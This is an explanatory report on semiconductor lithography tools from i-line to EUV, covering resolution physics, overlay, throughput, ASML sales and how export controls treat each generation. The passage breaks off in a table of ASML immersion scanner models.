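# Lithography tools from i-line to EUV, and where export controls on them draw the line

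## How lithography tools print a chip and how they are measured

Photolithography, or lithography, is the step in chipmaking that puts the circuit pattern onto the silicon. A machine shines light through a master image of the pattern, and its optics project a shrunken copy onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. A machine that prints finer patterns can make smaller transistors (the switches that do a chip's computing) and smaller wires between them. The machines come in generations, named mostly after the light they use: i-line, KrF, dry ArF, ArF immersion and extreme ultraviolet (EUV). ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon of Japan make nearly all of them. Export controls keep some generations from Chinese buyers but not others, and the rules set the limit using technical figures, mostly in nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre).

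Governments control these machines because the finest chips supply computing power for AI and military uses. Smaller transistors let a designer fit more of them on a chip and use less energy for each operation. AI accelerators, the processors that train and run neural networks, use both gains to provide more computing power. ASML's *Strategic report* adds that AI also needs far more memory chips than older computer designs did. Armed forces want the same computing power to simulate weapons and process radar and satellite data. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) treats advanced chips as a source of military capability. *Litho World & Commerce*, by a chip engineer who writes under the name Lithos Graphien, describes the American controls as an attempt to block China's computing for AI and military uses.

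### One layer, many times over

A chip is built in layers, and each layer goes through much the same cycle. First a deposition tool lays a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor over the wafer. Another machine then drips a liquid polymer, called photoresist or resist, onto the wafer and spins it. This flings off the surplus and leaves a coating that *Overview of Lithography*, a textbook chapter, puts at 0.1 to 2 micrometres thick. A short bake drives out the solvent.

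The wafer then enters the lithography machine. Sensors locate the earlier pattern, and the machine shifts the wafer so the new pattern will line up with it. Light then passes through the mask, a glass plate on which chromium blocks the light in the shape of the circuit. (EUV masks reflect the light instead.) The light changes the chemistry of the resist it strikes. Positive resist, the usual kind, becomes soluble (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*), while negative resist hardens. A developer liquid washes the soluble parts away and leaves a stencil. The print is not yet permanent, so if measurements show it is bad, the fab (the chip factory) can strip the resist and expose the wafer again.

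Etching makes the pattern permanent by using gases or chemical baths to remove the film wherever the resist leaves it bare. For some layers, the fab instead fires ions through the openings to change how well the silicon underneath conducts. It then removes the remaining resist, polishes the surface flat if the next layer requires it, and starts again. To make the electrical contacts, for example, the fab covers the finished transistors with insulating oxide, prints a pattern of small holes in the resist, etches through them down to the transistors, and fills the etched holes with metal.

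Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and the whole sequence takes months. The transistors and the lowest wires have the tightest patterns, while the upper wires are much broader, so a fab uses different machines for different layers. EUV machines print the most demanding layers of the newest chips. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines (KrF, dry ArF and ArF immersion) still print most of the industry's layers.

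### Steppers and scanners

No production lens can image a whole 300 mm wafer at once. The machine exposes one rectangle about the size of a postage stamp, called the exposure field, and a precise stage then moves the wafer to the next one. A stepper lights the entire mask while the wafer stands still. A scanner lights only a narrow slit and moves the mask and wafer past it in sync until the slit has covered the field. Most machines shrink the pattern fourfold, so the mask has to move four times as fast as the wafer. Scanning is mechanically harder, but the lens has to be near perfect only across a narrow strip, which makes a large, sharp lens much easier to build. All leading-edge machines are scanners. The terms are used loosely, and *Overview of Lithography* uses "wafer stepper" for both types.

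The fourfold reduction is a compromise. A stronger reduction makes the mask's errors and stray particles smaller in the image, and the first commercial stepper, the GCA DSW4800, reduced its image tenfold. But at tenfold reduction, a mask 152 mm square with a 10 mm border for handling fills a field only 13.2 mm on a side, too small for many processors. At fourfold reduction, the same mask could in principle fill a field 33 mm on a side.

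### The resolution formula

One formula governs how fine a pattern the optics can print:

**half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA**

Pitch is the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern, and half-pitch is half of that. When lines and gaps are equally wide, the half-pitch is also the width of a line. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. It equals n × sin θ, where θ is half the angle of the cone and n is the refractive index of whatever fills the space between lens and wafer. Air has an index of about 1, so a dry lens always has an NA below 1. Immersion machines fill the space with water, which has an index of about 1.44 for ArF light, to raise the NA. The last term, k1, stands for everything else, including illumination angle, mask design and resist quality.

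Engineers have spent decades reducing k1, but for a single exposure it cannot fall below 0.25. Yen (2020), in *Rayleigh or Abbe?*, traces this limit to the work of the microscopist Ernst Abbe in the 1870s and gives a short derivation. A mask with evenly spaced lines acts as a diffraction grating. It splits the light into one beam that continues straight ahead and others that spread to the sides, at wider angles when the lines are closer together. A single beam lights the wafer evenly, so stripes appear only where at least two beams meet and interfere. The pitch of those stripes is the wavelength divided by 2n × sin θ, where θ is now half the angle between the two beams. The lens can accept beams only up to its edge, where n × sin θ equals NA. The smallest possible pitch is therefore wavelength / (2 × NA), and the smallest half-pitch is 0.25 × wavelength / NA. If the lines on the mask are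 any closer, the second beam misses the lens and the wafer receives uniform light, from which no resist or software can recover the lines.

Getting near the floor requires tilting the light. If the light hits the mask straight on, the side beams leave symmetrically and each uses only half the width of the lens. *Depth of Focus*, part of a guide to optical lithography, derives a k1 of 0.5 for that case. If the light is tilted, the undiffracted beam enters at one edge of the lens and a side beam enters at the opposite edge, which halves the smallest attainable pitch.

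The limit applies to pitch rather than line width. A longer exposure of positive resist can make a line as thin as desired, but the pitch stays the same, so the chip gains no extra wires. Multiple patterning gets around the limit by building one layer in several steps that place new lines in the gaps.

A wider aperture also reduces depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp. Depth of focus is roughly inversely proportional to the square of NA. Raising NA from 0.33 to 0.55 in EUV cuts it by almost two-thirds, so the newest machines need thinner resist and flatter wafers.

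For each generation, the table shows the resolution the formula gives at the k1 floor of 0.25. It also lists the resolution of an actual machine and the corresponding k1.

| Generation | Wavelength (nm) | NA | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 (nm) | Resolution in practice (nm) | First commercial tool | First volume production | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-line | 365 | 0.65 | 140 | 220 (k1 0.39) | 1980s | around 1990 | 800 to 250 nm |
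| KrF | 248 | 0.93 | 67 | 110 at NA 0.80 (k1 0.35) | 1988 | mid-1990s | 180 to 130 nm |
| Dry ArF | 193 | 0.93 | 52 | 65 (k1 0.31) | 1998 | early 2000s | 130 to 65 nm |
| ArF immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 36 | 38 (k1 0.27) | 2006, after development tools from 2003 | by 2007 | 45 to 7 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10 | 13 (k1 0.32) | 2013 | 2018–2019 | 7 nm and below |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 6 | 8 (k1 0.33) | 2023 | 2027 (ASML's forecast) | 1.4 nm class |

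ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:400L DUV lithography system* and *TWINSCAN XT860N* give the practical figures for i-line and KrF, which are those of two current machines. The 65 nm figure is for a dry ArF model in GlobalSpec's *ASML Optics Datasheets for Lithography Equipment*. Graphien gives 38 nm as the working minimum for immersion, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives the two EUV values. The date of the first KrF tool, a Nikon, comes from SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*.

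The node column shows the nodes at which each generation printed, or is due to print, the finest layers. Its DUV and i-line ranges follow TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China’s Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025), which also dates ASML's first ArF machine to 1998. These boundaries are conventions, and Khan and colleagues end the i-line range at 350 nm and the KrF range at 150 nm. Older machines also still print the coarser layers of chips at nodes much finer than their own range.

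Dry ArF and ArF immersion use the same laser light, but immersion lowers the limit in the table from 52 to 36 nm, entirely because of the water and the larger lens it permits. EUV cuts the wavelength to a fourteenth, but its mirrors collect a much narrower cone of light than an immersion lens does, so the limit improves only about three and a half times.

Immersion scanners also came close to their resolution limit very early. ASML's announcement *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography* (2007) gave a resolution of 36.5 nm at an NA of 1.35, less than a nanometre above the formula's minimum. The much later model described in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* has the same NA. Old and new immersion scanners differ mainly in how accurately they align and how fast they run.

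### Pitch and node names

Chipmakers sell each manufacturing generation under a node name such as "7 nm". These names once tracked a dimension on the chip but no longer do. SemiAnalysis puts the minimum metal pitch (the spacing of the tightest wires) at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, at 64 nm for the 16 nm node, 40 nm for 7 nm and 28 nm for 5 nm. Between the 16 nm and 5 nm nodes, the number in the name shrank by a factor of 3.2, while the pitch shrank by a factor of 2.3.

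Pitches are what the formula needs. Lithographers usually run it backwards, as Graphien points out: the circuit fixes the half-pitch, and they solve for k1 to see how hard the exposure will be. For TSMC's wires the sums come out like this:

| TSMC node | Metal pitch (nm) | Half-pitch (nm) | k1 with ArF immersion (NA 1.35) | k1 with EUV (NA 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 64 | 32 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
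| 7 nm | 40 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 5 nm | 28 | 14 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

Every value in the immersion column is below 0.25, so an immersion scanner cannot print the tightest wires of even the 16 nm node in one exposure. Chipmakers who use one at these nodes depend on multiple patterning. EUV can print all three pitches in a single exposure, the last only narrowly. Resolution alone therefore does not determine which machines can make advanced chips, because a fab with enough time and money can use extra steps instead of a shorter wavelength. Export rules fix the value of k1, which they write as K, and use the formula to calculate a "minimum resolvable feature size" that may not match what the machine prints.

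### Overlay and throughput

A machine with fine enough resolution can still be useless for production if its patterns do not line up or it is too slow.

Overlay is the error, in nanometres, in aligning one printed pattern with an earlier one. At a 40 nm pitch, wire and gap are each about 20 nm wide. A contact that lands 20 nm off misses its wire, and a much smaller error can leave a poor connection or a short circuit to the next wire. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:400M* gives 20 nm as the overlay specification of a current i-line machine, which is adequate for the coarse layers that machine prints. The immersion scanner of 2007 achieved 4.6 nm. Tom's Hardware gives 1.3 nm for a recent immersion scanner, the NXT:2100i, and 0.7 nm for the newest high-NA EUV machine.

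Overlay figures depend on how they are measured. The lowest, called dedicated chuck overlay, comes from printing both patterns on the same scanner with the same wafer holder, or chuck. Export rules use this measure to set a limit. Fabs prefer to send each wafer to whichever scanner in a matched group is free, but according to Graphien, this nearly doubles the error compared with staying on one scanner. A fab can reduce the error by keeping a wafer on one scanner, taking more alignment measurements before each exposure, or stripping and reprinting wafers that come out badly. All of these take up scanner time. If 30% of wafers need reprinting, for example, the fab needs about 30% more scanners.

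Throughput is the number of wafers a machine exposes per hour. The i-line machine in the table handles at least 230 wafers an hour and the KrF machine 260. The NXT:2100i reaches 295, compared with 220 for ASML's main EUV model and 175 for the high-NA one. These rates are for one pass per wafer. A chip with 100 layers needs at least 100 passes, so a 295-wafer machine working without a break supplies enough exposures for about three finished wafers an hour.

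Speed is also why chipmakers use masks. Electron-beam machines draw patterns directly, with a resolution similar to that of advanced scanners, but they write line by line, and Khan and colleagues report that they are used mostly to make masks. A scanner transfers the whole field at once. In an example from *Overview of Lithography*, a single exposure of about a tenth of a second prints more than 256 billion contacts on four memory chips.

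TrendForce puts the price of DUV machines at $20 million to $50 million, while Tom's Hardware gives roughly $180 million for the main EUV model and $380 million for the high-NA model. A chipmaker without EUV can buy several immersion scanners for the price of one EUV machine. But a layer that needs three exposures instead of one takes three times as much scanner time, and each added exposure adds its own alignment error.

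## I-line, KrF and dry ArF tools: their introduction from the 1980s to the early 2000s and their use today

Nearly half of the lithography machines ASML sold in 2025 were i-line, KrF or dry ArF. Chipmakers adopted these three generations between about 1990 and the early 2000s, each several years after its first machine went on sale. The first machines offered at best modestly better resolution than the previous generation, which kept improving, and they needed new lens materials and resists. Sources can therefore differ by most of a decade on when a generation began, depending on whether they count from its first tool or its first mass-produced chips.

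### I-line: the same lamp, a shorter wavelength

The steppers of the early 1980s used the g-line, a narrow band of light at 436 nm from a mercury lamp. The lamp emits most of its useful light in a few such bands, and a filter lets only one of them through. The i-line, at 365 nm, is another of these bands, and it prints patterns 16% finer with the same aperture and k1. Glassmakers had to develop clearer glass for i-line lenses, because many types that are clear at 436 nm absorb some light at 365 nm, and a lens that absorbs light warms up and drifts out of focus.

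Nikon's *History* lists the NSR-1010i2 of 1984 as the world's first i-line stepper. It resolved 800 nm, while a g-line model of the same year resolved 1,000 nm. G-line steppers soon caught up because lens makers kept widening the aperture. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, Canon reached 800 nm with g-line light in 1986 and Nikon reached 750 nm in 1987. Those figures imply a k1 of nearly 0.8, about three times the value at which immersion scanners now operate, so engineers could still improve g-line resolution considerably. In 1989 Nikon released a g-line stepper and an i-line stepper that both resolved 650 nm.

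Chipmakers began using i-line tools in volume around 1990. The museum dates the switch to the 1990s, as the smallest dimensions on chips shrank from 800 to 500 nm. Nikon's i-line steppers then improved quickly, reaching 450 nm in 1993 and 350 nm in 1994.

The i-line stopped being used for the finest layers at 350 nm. The museum's account of the next generation, *KrF excimer laser step-and-scan exposure system*, gives this as the i-line's limit. The limit was practical rather than optical, since Nikon's *Semiconductor Systems* gives 280 nm for a current i-line machine and ASML's current model reaches 220 nm. In the mid-1990s, though, reaching those resolutions with the i-line would have required a much lower k1, while KrF light cut the wavelength by a third.

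TrendForce ends the i-line range at the 250 nm node, while Khan and colleagues end it at 350 nm. In 1997, as 250 nm chips were entering production, Nikon's new i-line stepper still resolved only 350 nm, while its new KrF stepper resolved 250 nm. This supports 350 nm as the i-line limit for the finest layers.

### KrF: a laser and a new kind of resist

Mercury lamps give little light at wavelengths much below the i-line, so moving to shorter wavelengths required a different source. A krypton fluoride laser sends an electrical discharge through a gas mixture containing krypton and fluorine. The two elements briefly form an excited molecule, which emits 248 nm light as it breaks apart. Lasers of this type are called excimer lasers. In 1986, according to the museum, AT&T and Matsushita proposed a practical way to print with one. Komatsu in 1987 and Cymer in 1988 developed lasers with the stable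 output and long life that a factory needs.

The lens also had to change, because fused silica was the only practical glass at 248 nm. An ordinary lens combines several kinds of glass so that their colour errors cancel out, but a lens made of one material focuses each wavelength at a slightly different distance. Laser makers solved this by narrowing the laser's light to a tiny band of wavelengths, which reduced its power somewhat.

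Resist was the harder problem. I-line resists absorb 248 nm light so strongly that little of it reaches the bottom of the coating. They also need a lot of light, because each absorbed photon changes at most about one molecule, and early KrF machines supplied little. The chemically amplified resist, which chemists at IBM had devised in the early 1980s, solved the problem. Light releases a small amount of acid in this resist. When the fab bakes the wafer after exposure, each acid molecule sets off a chain of reactions, often hundreds, that make the surrounding polymer soluble, so the resist needs far less light.

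Traces of ammonia and similar compounds in factory air neutralise the acid at the resist's surface and leave a skin that the developer cannot dissolve, so fabs had to filter their air and shorten the wait between exposure and baking. The acid also spreads a little during the bake, which blurs the pattern.

Nikon lists its 1988 NSR-1505EX, which had a resolution of 500 nm, as the world's first excimer stepper. The museum says ASML also developed a KrF stepper in the late 1980s, but ASML's first commercial KrF tool is usually dated to 1991. One would expect a gap of that size between a development machine and a product.

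Volume production began later than either date. Nikon's second KrF stepper, in 1991, resolved 450 nm. Its i-line steppers matched that in 1993 and beat it in 1994, with cheaper lamps and familiar resists. KrF gained a clear lead only in 1995, when Nikon introduced its first scanner, the NSR-S201A, with a resolution of 250 nm. Chipmakers moved their finest layers to KrF over the following years, at the 250 nm node, at least seven years after the first tool. SemiAnalysis says the NSR-1505EX eventually reached 250 nm, but Nikon lists that resolution only for later models.

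KrF then lasted longer than its wavelength alone would suggest. Lens makers raised the numerical aperture from 0.6 to 0.8 and then to 0.93, and the resolution of Nikon's KrF scanners improved from 250 nm in 1995 to 110 nm in 2002, less than half the wavelength of the light.

### Dry ArF: new lens crystals and a second change of resist

Replacing krypton with argon in the laser shortens the wavelength to 193 nm. The laser is otherwise similar, but lenses and resists again had to change. Fused silica absorbs more light at 193 nm, and years of laser pulses slowly make it denser, which distorts the image. Lens makers made some elements from calcium fluoride, a crystal that is hard to grow in large, flawless pieces. KrF resists did not work at this wavelength because their polymers contain ring-shaped carbon groups that absorb the light. The rings also help a resist survive etching, so transparent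 replacements tended to etch away too fast. Chemists eventually used acrylic polymers with bulky cage-shaped groups, which transmit the light and resist etching reasonably well.

Sources disagree about which dry ArF scanner came first. Nikon says its NSR-S302A of 1999 was the first in the world, but TrendForce dates ASML's first ArF machine to 1998. Both can be right only if they count different events, such as announcement and delivery. The NSR-S302A had a resolution of 180 nm, coarser than the 150 nm of Nikon's KrF scanner from the same year. Another ArF model that Nikon lists under 1999, the NSR-S305B, reached 110 nm. Its successors reached 100 nm in 2001, 80 nm in 2003 and 65 nm in 2004.

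Dry ArF entered volume production in the early 2000s. Some manufacturers used it for a few layers at the 130 nm node, and it became the normal choice for the finest layers at 90 nm. The 65 nm node was the last at which most chipmakers used it for those layers.

Resolution has not improved since. The NSR-S333F, a dry ArF scanner that Nikon introduced in 2025, still resolves 65 nm, and its numerical aperture of 0.92 is close to the limit for a dry lens. Nikon has improved speed and alignment instead. The new model exposes at least 300 wafers an hour with an overlay of 4 nm between machines, compared with 230 wafers and 5 nm for the standard version of its 2014 predecessor.

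### What the older tools print in an advanced chip

Only some layers of an advanced chip are critical, meaning they need the finest resolution or the tightest alignment the fab can get. The tightest pitch a machine type can print in a single exposure is twice its practical resolution, and this determines the oldest type that can handle a given layer. The right-hand column shows roughly which layers of a leading logic chip fall to each type.

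| Pitch of the layer | Oldest tool type that prints it in one exposure | Typical layers |
|---|---|---|
| 26 to 76 nm | EUV | Finest parts of the transistors, contacts, lowest wires |
| 76 to 130 nm | ArF immersion | Middle wiring |
| 130 to 220 nm | Dry ArF | Wider wiring, finer implant layers |
| 220 to 440 nm | KrF | Most implant layers, upper wiring |
| Above 440 nm | I-line | Large implant areas, top wiring, contact pads |

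Fabs also use machines that are less or more capable than this scheme calls for. Multiple patterning lets a machine print layers too fine for it to print in a single exposure. Conversely, a layer may need a better machine than its pitch requires because it must align closely with the layer below. Nikon's current KrF scanner, for example, has a machine-to-machine overlay of 15 nm, so it cannot print a coarse layer that must align with the one below to within 5 nm.

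Industry estimates for TSMC's 3 nm processes start at around 20 EUV layers, so Tom's Hardware's statement that EUV prints only "a handful" of the critical layers looks too low. Tom's Hardware also writes that immersion scanners handle most patterning steps, which is hard to confirm. ASML says that DUV machines print the majority of layers in chips, but it means all chips, and it counts dry and even i-line machines as DUV. If a chip had 100 layers and EUV printed 20, about 80 would remain for all the older light sources together. Immersion scanners print the critical ones among them, and dry ArF, KrF and i-line machines share the coarser remainder.

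Implant layers, where the fab fires ions into the silicon instead of etching, make up much of that remainder. The openings in the resist often cover whole groups of transistors, so they can be much wider than a single gate. The resist has to be thick enough to stop the ions, and KrF and i-line resists work well in thick coatings.

The wiring gets coarser towards the top of the chip because the upper wires carry power and signals over long distances, and thick, wide wires have less resistance. The lowest wires connect neighbouring transistors, so they have to be as tightly packed as the transistors. The top wires can be a micrometre or more across, so there is no benefit in printing them with a higher-resolution tool.

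3D NAND, the flash memory in phones and data centres, stacks its cells vertically. The fab deposits hundreds of alternating films and etches deep holes through all of them, so capacity grows mainly with the number of films and much less with finer patterns. At the edge of the stack, each film must extend slightly beyond the one above, like a step in a staircase, so that a contact can reach it. The fab makes these steps by printing one thick KrF resist pattern, etching one step, then trimming the resist back sideways and etching again, with many such cycles per exposure. The tightly spaced lines that read out the cells still need immersion scanners, but for most of the rest of the chip, etching and deposition are harder than lithography.

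Chip packaging is a new market for i-line tools. An AI accelerator typically combines processor and memory chips on a shared base whose wires are far coarser than those on the chips. In 2025 ASML shipped its first machine for this work, the i-line scanner XT:260. It shrinks the mask pattern twofold instead of fourfold, so one exposure can cover four times the area. ASML says it is up to four times as productive as existing machines. Nikon's DSP-100, also new in 2025, resolves 1,000 nm, the same as the company's first commercial stepper in 1980.

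Old machines also stay in service for decades. About 95% of the systems ASML sold in the last 30 years are still in use, including nearly all of the PAS 5500 machines, a family that dates from the early 1990s. ASML plans to support them until at least 2035. It says they make around two-thirds of the components in devices such as the latest smartphones. These are mostly sensors, power chips and similar parts, while newer machines make the main processor.

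### Sales and prices

ASML sold 327 lithography systems in 2025, 48 of them EUV, according to its *Financial performance*. Tom's Hardware counts 131 immersion scanners, which leaves 148 dry ArF, KrF and i-line machines. The same subtraction gives 245 for 2024, when ASML sold 129 immersion scanners according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) gives the most recent quarterly split, for July to September 2026.

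Immersion tools made up 42% of ASML's 2025 system sales, KrF 4%, dry ArF 2% and i-line 1%, according to Zacks. Applying these shares to ASML's total of €24.5 billion gives rough average prices.

| ASML tool type | Units 2024 | Units 2025 | Units Q3 2026 | Share of 2025 system sales | Average price 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 44 | 48 | 17 | 48% | about €240 million |
| ArF immersion | 129 | 131 | 45 | 42% | about €78 million |
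| Dry ArF, KrF and i-line | 245 | 148 | 59 | 7% | about €12 million |

The last average is the least certain because it is based on small, rounded shares, and it could be anywhere from €9 million to €14 million. The averages also mix different models and include refurbished machines. Even so, they show that the average immersion scanner costs well above TrendForce's range of $20 million to $50 million for DUV machines, and the average older machine well below it.

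In 2025, ASML's revenue fell by €0.3 billion for dry ArF tools and by €1.1 billion for KrF and i-line tools combined. Both were large drops from 2024, when revenue was €774 million for dry ArF and €1.99 billion for KrF alone, according to Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)*. ASML attributes the declines to weak demand for mainstream chips outside China. Chinese fabs making such chips were the main source of its non-EUV sales.

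Sales recovered somewhat in 2026. According to its second-quarter results, ASML sold 79 systems of all types in the first quarter and 91 in the second. It sold 121 in the third, including 19 i-line machines and 40 KrF and dry ArF machines. ASML earned €4.3 billion from everything except EUV that quarter. If immersion scanners still sold for about €78 million each, the 59 older machines averaged about €13 million, close to the 2025 estimate.

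Nikon and Canon overtook the American pioneer GCA in the 1980s, partly because their lenses enlarged the exposure field from 10 to 15 mm square. Together they held 70 to 80% of the lithography market until around 2000, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Japan Semiconductor Innovation 50*. ASML now has about 83%, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. The latest sales milestone in Nikon's company history is 8,000 lithography systems, reached by 2005. Nikon still offers every type except EUV, while Canon's most advanced optical machines are KrF. Buyers of i-line or KrF tools can therefore choose among three established makers, while only two make immersion scanners and only one makes EUV machines.

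### Used in advanced chips, or decisive for them

Every advanced chip passes through some of these older machines, but they do not determine whether a fab can make one, because an immersion scanner can print nearly any layer that a KrF machine prints, at a higher cost. If a chip had 40 layers printed on immersion scanners and 40 on older machines, a fab that lost the older machines could move their layers to immersion. It would then need about twice as many immersion scanners, each costing nearly seven times as much as the machine it replaced. This would be a serious expense and would cut output wherever immersion scanners are scarce. A fab without immersion or EUV scanners, however, cannot print the critical layers directly on its remaining machines.

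Khan and colleagues draw a similar distinction by looking for chokepoints, items that advanced chip production requires and that only the United States and its allies make. They name EUV and ArF immersion scanners as the most important chokepoints among lithography tools. I-line tools are the weakest candidate for a chokepoint, since SemiAnalysis reported in early 2023 that the Chinese toolmaker SMEE had already shipped working ones.

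SemiAnalysis nevertheless argues that controls would have to cover dry ArF and some KrF machines too. It calculates that, using a form of multiple patterning that turns each printed line into four, a KrF scanner could make the 64 nm metal pitch of TSMC's 16 nm node at a k1 of 0.48, and a dry ArF scanner could make the 40 nm pitch of the 7 nm node at a k1 of 0.385. A single exposure can comfortably achieve both k1 values. SemiAnalysis adds that even doubling the lithography cost at 14 nm would raise wafer cost by only about 19%.

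The arithmetic is right, but it covers only evenly spaced parallel lines. A circuit also needs cuts in those lines and contacts between layers, and the fab has to print these in separate exposures with the same coarse machine. At a 64 nm pitch each wire is about 32 nm wide, and the 15 nm overlay of Nikon's KrF scanner is nearly half that width. All the chips that SemiAnalysis cites as having reached 7 nm without EUV were made with immersion scanners.

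Dry ArF comes closer to being sufficient for these nodes. Doubling the lines would be enough for the 64 nm pitch, because the scanner would have to print a half-pitch of 64 nm, almost exactly the 65 nm that Nikon specifies. Its 4 nm overlay is also far better suited to the cuts and contacts. A determined fab might therefore make chips at the 16/14 nm node with dry ArF, slowly and with many extra exposures. At 7 nm it would have to quadruple the lines and place the cuts and contacts among wires only 20 nm wide. I-line and KrF tools are used to make every advanced chip but are not decisive for any logic node from 16 nm down. Dry ArF could matter at the oldest of those nodes if a fab had no immersion scanners.

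## ArF immersion and multiple patterning, 2003 to 2018

In the early 2000s, dry ArF lenses were nearing their maximum aperture, and the industry expected to move to a shorter wavelength again rather than put water under the lens. The next candidate was the fluorine laser, which emits at 157 nm. *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003), a trade-magazine article, puts the planned switch in 2007, at the 45 nm node.

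### Why the industry dropped 157 nm light

Ordinary fused silica absorbs too much 157 nm light, so lens makers had to use calcium fluoride for every element instead of just a few. Prototype machines then revealed that the crystal was birefringent, meaning that it bends light by slightly different amounts depending on the light's polarisation, the direction in which its waves vibrate. Each point on the mask therefore produces two images that do not quite coincide. The flaw remained even in stress-free crystal, although engineers had expected that removing the stress would cure it.

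Lens makers could cancel most of the error by combining elements cut in different directions through the crystal. But lens-quality material took about three months to produce, and the problem set development back 6 to 12 months. Intel, one of the first supporters of 157 nm, abandoned it in May 2003. Peter Silverman, who led Intel's lithography equipment development, said the masks and the pellicles (thin films that keep dust off the masks) would not be ready in time either. The German lens maker Schott disagreed and promised suitable lenses by 2007, and IBM and Texas Instruments still backed the technology.

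Intel planned instead to extend dry ArF to the 45 nm node with a 0.93 NA lens and then move to EUV. It made its 45 nm chips on dry scanners but adopted immersion at the next node.

Most other chipmakers moved to immersion at 45 nm. *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law* (Hofman, 2023) traces ASML's programme to a December 2001 conference on 157 nm lithography, where participants discussed putting a layer of purified water under the lens. Microscope makers had used the technique for centuries, and IBM had described it for lithography in the 1980s. Water shortens the wavelength of light by a factor equal to its refractive index, so ArF light goes from 193 nm in air to about 134 nm in water, well below the fluorine laser's 157 nm. The fluorine laser could not easily gain the same advantage, because water absorbs its light. Immersion also let chipmakers keep their ArF lasers, masks and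 resists.

Seven main technologies competed to be the next generation of lithography, among them 157 nm, EUV and electron projection, and 193 nm immersion came out ahead, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing*. The article's forecast was that immersion might delay EUV from 2009 to 2012, but the actual delay was several years longer. By mid-2004, according to *Status of 157-nm optical lithography* (2005), immersion had overtaken 157 nm, whose developers had solved many of their problems too slowly.

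### How water raises the aperture

A dry lens with an NA of 0.93 collects light at up to 68 degrees from the vertical. Widening the cone further gains very little, since NA is n × sin θ and the sine cannot exceed 1. Light that would need an NA above 1 cannot leave a dry lens, because it strikes the bottom surface at so shallow an angle that it reflects back into the glass.

Water's refractive index, about 1.44, is much closer to that of the lens, so these beams pass through. At an NA of 1.35, the sine of the angle in the water is 1.35 / 1.44, or 0.94, which gives an angle of about 70 degrees. The angle is almost the same in the best dry scanner, which has an NA of 0.93, so nearly all of the increase to 1.35 comes from the water.

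A fab that does not need finer patterns can use the water to gain depth of focus instead. The beams that form a given pattern travel closer to vertical in water than in air, so the image blurs more slowly above and below the best focus. At an NA of 0.85, typical of the lenses ASML had in 2003, water increases depth of focus by about 70%. This made early immersion machines useful even though their apertures were no larger than those of dry machines.

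Using the new range still required a larger lens. A design made only of lenses becomes impractically large at numerical apertures well above 1, so the German optics company Zeiss added curved mirrors to the lens column, creating what is called a catadioptric design. ASML first used it in an immersion scanner in 2006, raising the NA to 1.2.

With water, the theoretical maximum numerical aperture is 1.44, and 1.35 is 94% of that. A larger aperture would require a liquid and a final lens element with higher refractive indices. Researchers tested candidates for both, but toolmakers gave up on them around 2009, and no production scanner has exceeded 1.35.

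### Bubbles, droplets and evaporation

An immersion scanner wets only the part of the wafer under the lens, holding a small puddle there while the wafer moves at half a metre a second or more. A bubble in the puddle scatters light and spoils the image. A droplet left behind can soak into the resist or leave a watermark as it dries, and either can ruin the pattern. Moving the wafer more slowly would have kept the puddle intact, but the machine would then have exposed too few wafers to pay for itself.

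ASML confined the water with an immersion hood, a ring around the last lens element. Hofman quotes an ASML executive who credits later versions with tripling the wafer's speed while cutting defects tenfold. Resist makers also helped, first with water-repellent coatings over the resist and later with resists that needed no such coating. ASML's 2006 slide deck *40 nm and below* reports a test at 500 mm per second that produced only three immersion defects, and concludes that defect levels had become comparable to those of dry machines.

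Evaporation cools the wafer and makes it shrink. A temperature drop of 0.01°C shortens a free 300 mm wafer by about 8 nm, which is more than the overlay error of the first production machines. Nikon designed its nozzle to prevent evaporation and gave the scanner a second stage that checks the machine's calibration each time a new wafer arrives.

ASML's dry scanners already had two wafer stages. The scanner exposes a wafer on one stage while it measures the next wafer on the other, and then the stages swap places. This suited immersion well, because the scanner could measure wafers in air with proven sensors and needed water only for the exposure.

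### The first tools and the first volume chips

ASML's prototype, the AT:1150i, had produced its first images by autumn 2003, and in December the company announced a pre-production model, the XT:1250i. By the end of 2004 TSMC had used early ASML machines to make working 90 nm chips, which dry scanners could also print. The next model, the XT:1400i, had an NA of 0.93 and shipped in mid-2005, according to Silicon Semiconductor.

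The first machines with a numerical aperture (NA) above 1 followed in early 2006. In January, Nikon (2006) shipped the NSR-S609B, with an NA of 1.07, for mass production of 55 nm memory chips, and called it the world's first production immersion system. ASML (2005) had promised its XT:1700i, with an NA of 1.2, for the same quarter. ASML had delivered immersion scanners earlier, so Nikon's claim holds only if those count as development tools, which is reasonable because they could print nothing finer than a dry scanner could.

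Volume production at the 45 nm node began in 2007. In June, Panasonic (2007) started making 45 nm processors for consumer electronics on a scanner with an NA above 1, and called its process the first of its kind. TSMC (2007) planned to start production with immersion in September. AMD and IBM expected their first 45 nm products made with immersion in mid-2008. Immersion reached volume production less than six years after the 2001 conference, while KrF took at least seven years from its first commercial stepper. Much of the difference is probably due to immersion being able to reuse the lasers, masks and resists from dry ArF.

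### ASML's immersion scanners from 2006 to 2024

Later export rules distinguish between ASML's immersion models. The table gives same-machine overlay, which for most models from the NXT:1965Ci onwards means dedicated chuck overlay.

| Model | First shipped | NA | Same-machine overlay (nm) | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XT:1700i | 2006 | 1.20 | 7 | 122 |
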